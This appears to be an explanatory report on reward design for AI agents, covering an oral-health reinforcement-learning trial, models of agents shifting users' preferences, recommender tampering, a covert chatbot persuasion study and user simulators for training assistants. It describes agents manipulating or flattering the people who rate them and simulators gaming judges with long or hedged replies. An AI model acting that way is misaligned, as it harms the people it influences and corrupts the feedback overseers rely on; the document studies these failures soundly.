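Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles enrolled in a trial of the app. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the reward kept the form $Q - C$. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used data from 72 participants to examine what the algorithm had learned. For each of 16 situations, it compared the algorithm's estimates with those from 500 simulated trials in which prompts had no benefit in that situation.

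The algorithm had learned that a prompt helps in the evening if the person has brushed poorly, has had few prompts and did not open the app the day before. It had also learned that a prompt does not help in the morning if the person brushes almost ideally, has had a prompt on 45% of recent occasions and opened the app the day before. A third apparent pattern, for poor brushers in the morning, could easily have been due to chance.

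These patterns fit the designers' expectations, but the algorithm was estimating $R$, which includes the designers' own penalty, so its estimates do not directly show how prompts affected brushing. This effect was the trial's main question, according to its registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, and Trella and colleagues left the analysis for later work. The trial may also provide little evidence about fatigue, because participants received a prompt in only about a third of the half-day periods, well below the level at which the penalty starts.

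Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that early in the trial, very few participants had prompts scheduled, because a server had sent some participants blank schedules. Staff noticed, and the team fixed the fault the next working day.

Bad timing lasted much longer. The app scheduled its prompts using the brushing times that participants had given before the trial. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and a brushing, the person had brushed before the prompt. If the algorithm matched those prompts with the earlier brushings, as the half-day periods suggest, many of its rewards measured brushing that the prompt could not have affected, and prompts looked less useful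 than well-timed ones would have.

Gullapalli and colleagues now predict when each person will brush and schedule the prompt ahead of that time. On the recorded data, this raised the share of prompt times that fell in the three hours before brushing from 43% to 52–54%. A randomised trial is already using the method. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists an Oralytics trial with 230 participants, running from January 2026 to September 2027. The trial compares people who receive coaching with people who only have their brushing recorded, so it can show whether the coaching works but not how much the penalty contributes.

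### When the person's judgement changes

A toothbrush counts seconds in the same way whether or not its owner likes the app. A person who gives the reward herself can come to count differently, and the agent can bring that about. Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to cover this case. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

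The new element is $\theta$, the person's cognitive state, which covers everything that affects how she judges, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. $\Theta$ is the set of all such states that she could reach. $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the reward for a step as judged by a person in state $\theta$, so the same step can have several rewards. The transition function becomes

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

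An action can therefore change the world, the person's way of judging, or both. In the booking example, finding a better flight changes $s$, while talking up the one already found changes only $\theta$.

The old formula works mathematically if the designer adds $\theta$ to the ordinary state, but the designer must still decide which $\theta$ to use to evaluate each step. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every $\theta$ that the person could reach.

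Under one definition, a policy influences the person if her judgement develops differently from how it would have if the agent had done nothing. This definition is deliberately broad and includes manipulation, good teaching and accidental side effects.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can either show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants to be shown more, or do nothing, which returns him to his usual self. The value of doing nothing comes from an example in the paper's appendix with the same mathematical structure.

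| Who judges the step | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual self | −100 | +10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

Suppose each step counts as Bob judges it at the time. His usual self judges the first conspiracy theory, and the conspiracy theorist judges the rest. Over $H$ steps, the two policies earn

$$\text{show every time: } -100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200 \qquad\qquad \text{do nothing: } 10H$$

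Over two steps, doing nothing yields a total reward of 20, while showing him conspiracy theories yields 0. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories yields 100 and doing nothing yields 30, and the gap grows by 90 with every further step. In an endless interaction with discounted rewards, showing him conspiracy theories yields more whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.55.

One objection is that the sum treats a point from Bob's usual self as equal to a point from his conspiracy theorist self. If his usual self hates the idea so much, perhaps he should rate it at −10,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy theorist could raise his own numbers in response, and neither self would have a reason to stop. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the total measures Bob's welfare, but it doesn't protect him, because an agent trained on his ratings will add them up anyway.

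### Present, initial or final preferences

A designer might try to solve the problem by letting a different Bob judge. Over three steps, the choice has these results:

| Whose judgement counts | Show every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob at the start, as his usual self | −300 | 30 |
| Bob at the start, already a conspiracy theorist | 300 | −300 |
| Bob at the end | 300 | 30 |

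An agent rewarded according to a person's present preferences can gain by making that person easier to please. Recommender systems that add up clicks work roughly this way. The approach sounds respectful because the person who lives through a moment is the one who rates it.

Using final preferences is appealing because people often understand an experience better afterwards. But this objective gives the agent even more freedom to influence them. Bob's dislike of the first conspiracy theory no longer counts, so influencing him yields a higher reward after a single step, 100 compared with 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training on people's judgements of finished answers. A model can get a good rating by flattering the rater or sounding authoritative, as long as the effect lasts until the rating.

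Judging the agent by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out as his usual self. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps him one. If he drifts back by chance, the agent turns him into a conspiracy theorist again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They give the example of a therapy chatbot whose reward model was trained on a client's preferences when he approved of his unhealthy thoughts. The chatbot would keep encouraging those thoughts even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the reward model may not help, because someone who is locked in may confirm that he likes things as they are.

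Rewarding an agent according to a person's initial preferences doesn't even rule out new influence on that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although a poet's life would make him miserable. An agent that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he rates every step at −10.

### Eight objectives compared

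Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives in all, including some that earlier researchers had proposed or used implicitly.

| Objective | How it judges the agent | What the agent does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person at each step | Influences him if there are more than two steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By the person at the end | Influences him, even with one step | The agent can shape its own judge |
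| Initial reward | By the person at the start | Leaves him as he started, by influence if necessary | Lock-in, and sometimes new influence |
| Natural shifts reward | By the person as she would have become without the agent | Nothing | Cannot credit growth that the agent makes possible, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the person at each step, but the agent may not alter how her judgement develops | Nothing | Often forbids everything except doing nothing |
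| Myopic reward | By the person now, counting only the next step | Nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Allows influence that pays immediately, and limits useful planning |
| Privileged reward | By one fixed standard that the designer picks | Depends on the standard | Somebody has to decide which standard is right |
| ParetoUD | By every way of judging that the person could reach | Nothing | Often forbids everything except doing nothing |

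ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It gives every possible version of the person a veto. Let $G_\theta(\pi)$ be the average total reward of a policy $\pi$ over an episode when the person in state $\theta$ judges every step. ParetoUD allows the policy only if

$$G_\theta(\pi) \ge G_\theta(\text{do nothing}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Under ParetoUD, the designer picks an allowed policy that no other allowed policy can improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. In Bob's case, his usual self vetoes the conspiracy theories. ParetoUD still permits influence that every version of the person welcomes, which the constrained objective rules out. The difference was small in five worked examples, where ParetoUD chose something other than the default action only once and the constrained objective never did.

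The example that supplied the value of doing nothing shows why a better formula may not help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad she got it and wants more. Her rewards and transitions are numerically identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but no objective that uses only these numbers can do both.

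One could answer that the numbers leave out things that matter, such as whether a person changed for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this omission, but they doubt that designers could ever measure everything relevant. One could also deny that nudging Diana is right, since it overrides what she wants now. Both answers require a judgement about which changes in a person are legitimate, and the reward function can't supply that judgement.

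Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be useful in many settings. They built their examples to make objectives fail, so the examples prove that these failures are possible but don't show how common they are. They also assumed that the designer knows every $R_\theta$ and how the person changes. Real designers know much less, which makes choosing an objective harder.

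### How the horizon changes the incentive

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether a shorter horizon makes influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that a longer horizon has three separate effects.

A longer training horizon lets an agent learn more kinds of influence. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, an agent whose training counts rewards over only five cannot learn to do it.

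A longer horizon also gives the agent more time to recover the reward it loses by changing the person, as with Bob. The researchers prove a general version for cases in which the person can change once and not change back. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, influence is always optimal under real-time reward when the horizon is long enough. The agent loses reward once but gains at every later step, so the gains eventually outweigh the loss.

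But with a longer horizon, the reward can reflect harm that appears only later. Clickbait gets a click now but makes readers trust the site less later. An agent rewarded only for the next click will choose it, while one rewarded over a longer period may not. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube as having successfully tested longer horizons for this reason.

All three effects can occur in one problem. In an example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence takes two steps, each of which earns −10. After that, the person rates the agent's actions at 9, then 8, then 7, and so on downwards. With a horizon of one step, influence is impossible. For longer horizons, the totals are:

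| Horizon | Influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Influencing the person increases the agent's reward only when the horizon is 6 to 15 steps. Shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 would create an incentive to influence the person, while shortening it from 10 to 4 would remove that incentive. A real system can influence people in many ways, each with its own range of horizons at which it is rewarded. Lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait might let the system learn how to make people addicted. Shortening the horizon is therefore only a partial remedy.

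The Oralytics algorithm maximizes reward only one step ahead, so it has no incentive to reshape people over several weeks, and the penalty covers the delayed harm that its designers already expected. Under this compromise, the algorithm also cannot discover delayed benefits, such as a habit built by a series of prompts.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed, are an obvious place to look for preference shift because they interact with the same users for years and often learn from clicks. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the term "user tampering" for a recommender that raises its reward by changing its users. They use a causal diagram of the recommendation problem to trace how this could happen, and argue that remedies for similar kinds of tampering would not work here. In their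 simulation of a simple media service, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, learned to recommend items that changed the simulated users' preferences.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a penalty for such changes, also on simulated users. They judged the recommendations by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed if the system had recommended items at random. For recommenders trained with full knowledge of how users change, the scores were:

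| Preferences used for judging | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, users were highly satisfied with items that their former selves would not have valued. The penalty reversed this but reduced satisfaction at the time by about 30%. A company that measures only current reactions would conclude that the penalty had made its product worse.

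The recommender also needs a good model of its users. The recommender without a penalty appeared less harmful when the researchers judged it by estimated preferences instead of the simulator's true ones. Its score rose from −0.08 to 1.28 by initial preferences, and from −1.09 to 2.05 by preferences under random recommendations. A company has only estimates, so it could miss some of the damage.

In both studies, the users' tastes could shift because the researchers had programmed them to. The experiments show that an agent can learn to exploit such shifts, but not how easily real tastes shift or whether any commercial recommender has learned to shift them. Carroll and colleagues said in 2024 that this was still an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to compare similar users who received different recommendations, because people's interests also change with age, friends and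 the news.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) made that kind of comparison in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

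Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The large effect fits other experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems beat champion debaters and were almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

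Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also argues that this power may be hard to turn into real influence.

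The result is reassuring for reward design because an assistant that people use for recipes and spreadsheets seems to have little power over their politics, even when it tries to change them. Such weak influence also reduces the incentive in Bob's example, which assumes that the first attempt always works. If each attempt had a 1% chance of converting him, and he then stayed converted while the system kept running, influencing him would start to increase total reward after about 190 steps instead of three. Most conversations are shorter than that, but a feed that someone checks every day can last that long.

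The result is less reassuring when the agent gains by changing a person's views on the topic already under discussion. A customer who asks about flights is discussing them openly, so an assistant that talks up the $380 ticket is closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. Her preferences may also be weaker than political views, since few people have a firm opinion about a particular ticket. The change also needs to last only until she presses the thumbs-up that the agent is rewarded for.

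The experiment also measured the average effect of one persuasive strategy. An agent trained with reinforcement learning can search for strategies that work and treat each user differently, so it could earn reward from a few susceptible people while the average effect across users hardly changed. Researchers have studied this possibility by training chatbots directly on feedback from simulated users.

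## Simulated users: how they are built and how far they resemble people

A simulated user takes over at least one of a person's three roles. It reacts to the agent, and in many systems it also grades the agent, but it doesn't live with the results, such as having to take a flight the agent booked. If it reacts or grades differently from real users, the agent learns behavior that suits the simulated user rather than real ones.

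### The training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained chat assistants with several different simulators. Their loop is typical. For the booking assistant, one episode would go like this:

1. The simulator receives a hidden goal, such as moving a basic economy ticket to a later date. The agent never sees this goal.
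2. The simulator writes an opening message, for example "I need to change my flight."
3. The agent reads the conversation so far and replies, perhaps after calling a software tool.
4. The simulator reads the reply and writes the customer's next message.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the simulator produces a marker that ends the conversation, or until the conversation reaches a limit. Suh and colleagues allowed five user messages, which covers 91% of the real chats in their data.
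6. A judge scores the conversation. In this experiment, two language models read the hidden goal and the whole conversation, and each gave a score from 0 to 10. The reward was the average.
7. The training algorithm makes the agent's replies in high-scoring conversations more likely.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, write steps 3 and 4 as two random draws. In the notation used here, with $h_t$ for the conversation so far, $c$ for the hidden goal and $u$ for the simulator, they are

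$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad x_{t+1} \sim u(\cdot \mid c, h_t, a_t)$$

The agent's reply $a_t$ depends only on what it can see, while the customer's next message $x_{t+1}$ also depends on the goal. Changing $u$ changes the conversations the agent learns from, even if the tasks and the scoring stay the same.

The score can come from a check of the final database, as in τ-bench, from a separate judge, or from the model that plays the customer. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), the simulator rates each reply from the user's point of view, and the agent's reward is the average rating. This gives feedback on every turn and needs no second model. But if the simulator is too easily swayed by, say, confident apologies, they can make it both cooperate and give a high rating. A separate judge would catch this unless it were swayed in the same way.

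### From rules to language models

The oldest simulators follow hand-written rules. One kind, the agenda-based simulator, keeps a goal and an ordered list of things the customer still has to say, such as the booking number, the new date and a question about fees. It moves the date to the top if the agent asks for it, and adds a correction at the top if the agent gets the date wrong. Such a simulator needs little computation and stays on task, but it does only what its designer thought of. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) adds that deterministic simulators, which always give the same reply in the same situation, can't reproduce the variation among real users.

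They preferred statistical simulators, which developers use in two phases. In the first phase, the developers fit a model to recorded dialogues. Suppose that 70 of 100 callers who were asked for a destination gave only the destination, 20 also gave a date and 10 said something irrelevant. The simulator then produces these three responses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In the second phase, the agent learns from the simulator by trial and error. With Q-learning, the agent adjusts the value of an action after every simulated response:

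$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much one response changes the estimated value of an action. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, if asking for confirmation currently has a value of 2, gives a reward of $-1$ and leads to a state with a value of 10, its new value is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 9 = 2.7$. A single response is weak evidence, but the simulator can generate as many as the agent needs.

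NJFun's developers counted transitions in their recorded calls instead of using a simulator. Schatzmann and colleagues point out that this works only for small problems. One research group's dialogue system had around $10^{87}$ possible states, while annotated collections typically held about a thousand dialogues. A simulator also lets the agent try strategies that don't appear in the recordings. However, the simulator then has to extrapolate how people would respond to them, so missing data causes errors in the simulated user instead of in the estimated values.

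Schatzmann and colleagues wanted simulated users to vary as much as a real population, with each user's patience, expertise and cooperativeness staying consistent within a dialogue. They also wanted the simulator to be simple enough to fit to little data. These aims conflict. A model that considers only the agent's last question needs little data, but the customer it simulates may ask to fly to Boston in one turn and Denver in the next.

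Large language models made it possible to build a simulator without user data. The developer instructs a model to play a customer with a certain goal, as in τ-bench. Suh and colleagues tried three versions. The first used plain instructions, including a request not to be too detailed. The second began with a real user's opening message. The third added a random personality, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers. All three relied on a model trained to be a helpful assistant, and such a model tends to stay helpful when it plays a customer.

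Developers can also train a language model on real chats to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. This makes the wording and pace more natural, but the simulator may stray from its assigned goal. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one such simulator, UserLM-8B, ended the conversation before stating all its requirements. Simulated users also tend to be too similar to one another. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) addresses this by giving the simulator a learned description of an individual user.

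### Training a simulator is a reward problem too

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to make a simulator more lifelike. They then need a reward for resembling a person, and the simulator can exploit that reward just as an agent can.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small language model to predict the next line in everyday conversations. Another copy of the same small model acted as judge. It compared each prediction with the line a person had written and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including the same information. During training, the score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model could reason before answering. But the model became worse at predicting people:

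| Training | Average log-probability of the real line | Comparisons won against the real line |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Imitation, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

A log-probability closer to zero means the model gave the person's actual words a higher probability. For the last column, two annotators chose the more appropriate of two lines without knowing which was real, so 50% would mean they had no overall preference.

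The judge-trained models had learned to write very long replies, repeat recent lines, reaffirm details and ask needless questions. Some put several possible replies in parentheses, which raised the chance that one would match. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some tricks and added a reward based on length, but the models learned others. The tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, which was too expensive to use in training.

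Imitation avoids the judge by rewarding the probability of what the person really wrote. Adding reasoning makes this harder, because many lines of reasoning $z$ could lead from a conversation $x$ to the real reply $y$. The researchers therefore maximised a lower bound:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

Reasoning earns reward only if it makes the person's own words more likely, so there is no judge who might favor a long-winded answer. The advantage of adding reasoning is uncertain, because the annotators compared only 100 dialogues and the two imitation methods differed by 2.5 percentage points.

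Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, kept a judge but asked it a different question. The judge sees a user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible next messages, one real and one simulated. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message seems more likely to come from the user, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

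A score of 4, where neither message seems more authentic, earns 0.5. Any score from 5 to 7 earns 0.67. The researchers added this cap because a message that looks much more human than a real human's is probably exploiting the judge, which they had seen in early experiments. They also penalised messages much shorter or longer than the real one.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real message from each pair. The table shows how often people picked the simulated one.

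| Simulator's training | Chats with an assistant | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real message | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

A perfect simulator would score 50%. Wang and colleagues present the 57% as the best result for chats, and it was significantly higher than the other two, but it means people took the simulated messages for real more often than the real ones. The cap was supposed to prevent this. The simulator may have learned what people expect a typical user to write. In one of the paper's examples, the real user abruptly changed the subject, while every model stayed on topic.

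The two papers' results on judges seem to conflict. Gandhi and colleagues got far better results from rewarding the probability of the real reply than from rewarding a judge's score, but in an automatic evaluation by Wang and colleagues, both of their judge-based rewards beat a probability reward. Wang and colleagues used a judge with 397 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, penalised replies of unusual length and started with a model already trained to imitate users. They also left out the imitation term that Gandhi and colleagues had combined with the probability reward. Plausibly, a judge can work if it is hard to fool, but neither paper tests this directly.

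Both methods score one message at a time, whereas a simulator has to get through a whole conversation. Gul and colleagues score complete conversations with

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal that the simulator communicates. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier rates the messages as probably written by a person, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation after covering the whole goal and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too soon. A simulator that recites its entire goal in the first message and then leaves might score $1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2$. One that sounds natural but leaves after covering 80% of the goal scores $0.8 + 1 - 0.2 = 1.6$.

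With a fixed classifier, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing far longer messages and having shorter conversations. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output. They also give the simulator a vaguer version of the goal than the judge has, so it can't earn full coverage by paraphrasing its instructions.

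The resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced a valid conversation 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. A valid conversation had to pass the quality check, end properly, cover at least 80% of the goal and be classified as human-written by at least one of three automatic detectors. No people judged the conversations. The detector condition is lenient, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed its goals well when instructed to play the user, met it in only 10.2% of conversations.

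Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, to be difficult in realistic ways. They derived 13 awkward behaviours from conversations in which people had reported what they were thinking. The most common, at 40.7% of the cases found, was judging the assistant by a criterion the user never mentioned. Others included adding new requirements and refusing to answer questions. The simulator earns reward for showing an assigned behaviour at a suitable moment, but only half as much if it describes the behaviour instead of acting it out.

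### 451 people in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with real people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and gave them 165 airline and retail tasks. Three people attempted each task, producing 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Participants then said whether the agent had completed their task and rated qualities such as its efficiency and how human it seemed. The researchers also ran 31 language models as customers on the same tasks.

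They summarise the comparison in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\left(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\right)$$

The four $D$ terms compare behaviour:

- $D_1$ covers communication style, such as politeness and message length.
- $D_2$ covers how much information customers give and how early.
- $D_3$ covers uncertainty and clarifying questions.
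- $D_4$ covers reactions to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

Each term averages several measures. If a measure has the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

For example, people used polite expressions in 15.3% of their messages, and GPT-4o used them in 49.0% of its messages. The politeness score is therefore $2 \times 15.3 / 64.3 \times 100$, or about 48.

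Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much the agent's success rate with simulated customers differs from its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, calculate the difference in each group, and average the differences, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. Eval is 100 minus the average difference between simulated and human survey answers, where the difference is a percentage of the survey scale.

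| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Task outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
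| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators, but still 16.7 points below people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model which scored 69.5. The four models trained specifically to imitate people or play characters scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

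The simulators' main fault was cooperating too much. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a participant who wanted to return an air purifier gave a name and postcode only when asked, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o finished the same task in three turns, using complete, polite sentences. When the agent opened the wrong booking in another task, the participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested what to do next.

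These differences make the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. It completed fewer with the four specialised models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions, not to greater realism. A success rate close to the human one is weak evidence of a good simulator, because simulated customers who are too helpful on some tasks and too confused on others can still produce it.

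The problem persists with newer models. Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations when three leading models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people and GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from a better agent rather than easier customers.

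A simulator can also help an agent succeed by violating its instructions, for instance by revealing something it was supposed to withhold. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the simulated user had violated its instructions in almost a quarter of successful conversations. Designers can check for violations without recruiting human participants, but a simulator that follows its instructions may still behave unlike a real customer.

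### Generous ratings and a reward that misses them

Zhou and colleagues also asked the models to fill in the survey. GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average, rated the agent as more human-like than the participants did, by 55% of the scale. Its overall score was higher than theirs by 18% of the scale, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. An agent trained on such ratings would get little reward for sounding less robotic, because the simulated customer already rates it as human-like.

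The automatic τ-bench reward matched people's verdicts poorly. When the reward was 0, people still considered the task successful 70.6% of the time. When it was 1, they considered 33% of tasks failed or only partly completed, so they were no more likely to report success than when it was 0. The association between the reward and people's verdicts was 0.168, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. People's ratings of efficiency, smoothness and the other qualities also barely differed between tasks with a reward of 0 and tasks with a reward of 1.

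Either the customers or the database check could be wrong. A customer can't see the database, so she may be satisfied with an agent that changed the wrong order and told her everything was fine. The check can be wrong because this version of the benchmark contains the faulty answer keys that Cuadron and colleagues found. Either way, the result shows that the two rewards would train different agents, so a designer who wants both correct records and satisfied customers has to measure both.

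### How far the comparison can be trusted

The human standard is also limited, because the participants were playing customers, with no money or holiday at stake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) raises this point and compares simulators with real purchase outcomes. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had not followed their instructions well enough. In a trial on 51 conversations, the model rejected 15, six of which a human reviewer would have kept. Real customers are probably less orderly than the people in this study.

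The index is a rough measure. It gives its six parts equal weight and detects much of the behaviour by matching words, so "instead" can count as a change of plan even if nothing has gone wrong. It also compares averages across conversations. Suppose half of all real customers are always polite and half never are. A simulator would get a perfect score for politeness if every customer it played were polite in half of their messages, although no real customer behaves that way.

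Making a prompted simulator more realistic takes more than asking it to behave like a person. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its frustration did not increase. Overall, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

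### Which people a simulator resembles

Zhou and colleagues compared simulators with a single group of mostly English-speaking Americans. *Lost in Simulation* divides its participants by country, dialect and age. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and most groups had about 40 people. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

Before involving people, the researchers changed only the model that played the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who replaced an old simulator with a new one could mistake this nine-point increase for an improvement in the agent.

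In the United States, the study compared speakers of Standard American English with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between success rates with people and with simulated customers across six levels of difficulty.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
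| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American dialects remained significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It reached almost 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although one of the two dialect groups at that age had only 22 people. Success did not differ significantly between countries. The simulator fitted speakers of Standard American English better than any other group, so a developer relying on it would miss some of the agent's problems with other customers.

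Part of the calibration error comes from the study's design. The researchers chose tasks by the agent's success rate in five simulated attempts, then used the same rates for the comparison. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has about a one in three chance of failing all five attempts, so some tasks labelled 0% were easier than their label implied. This may help explain why the agent solved 30.8% of the tasks labelled 0% with American participants. It can't explain the differences between groups, because all groups drew from the same tasks.

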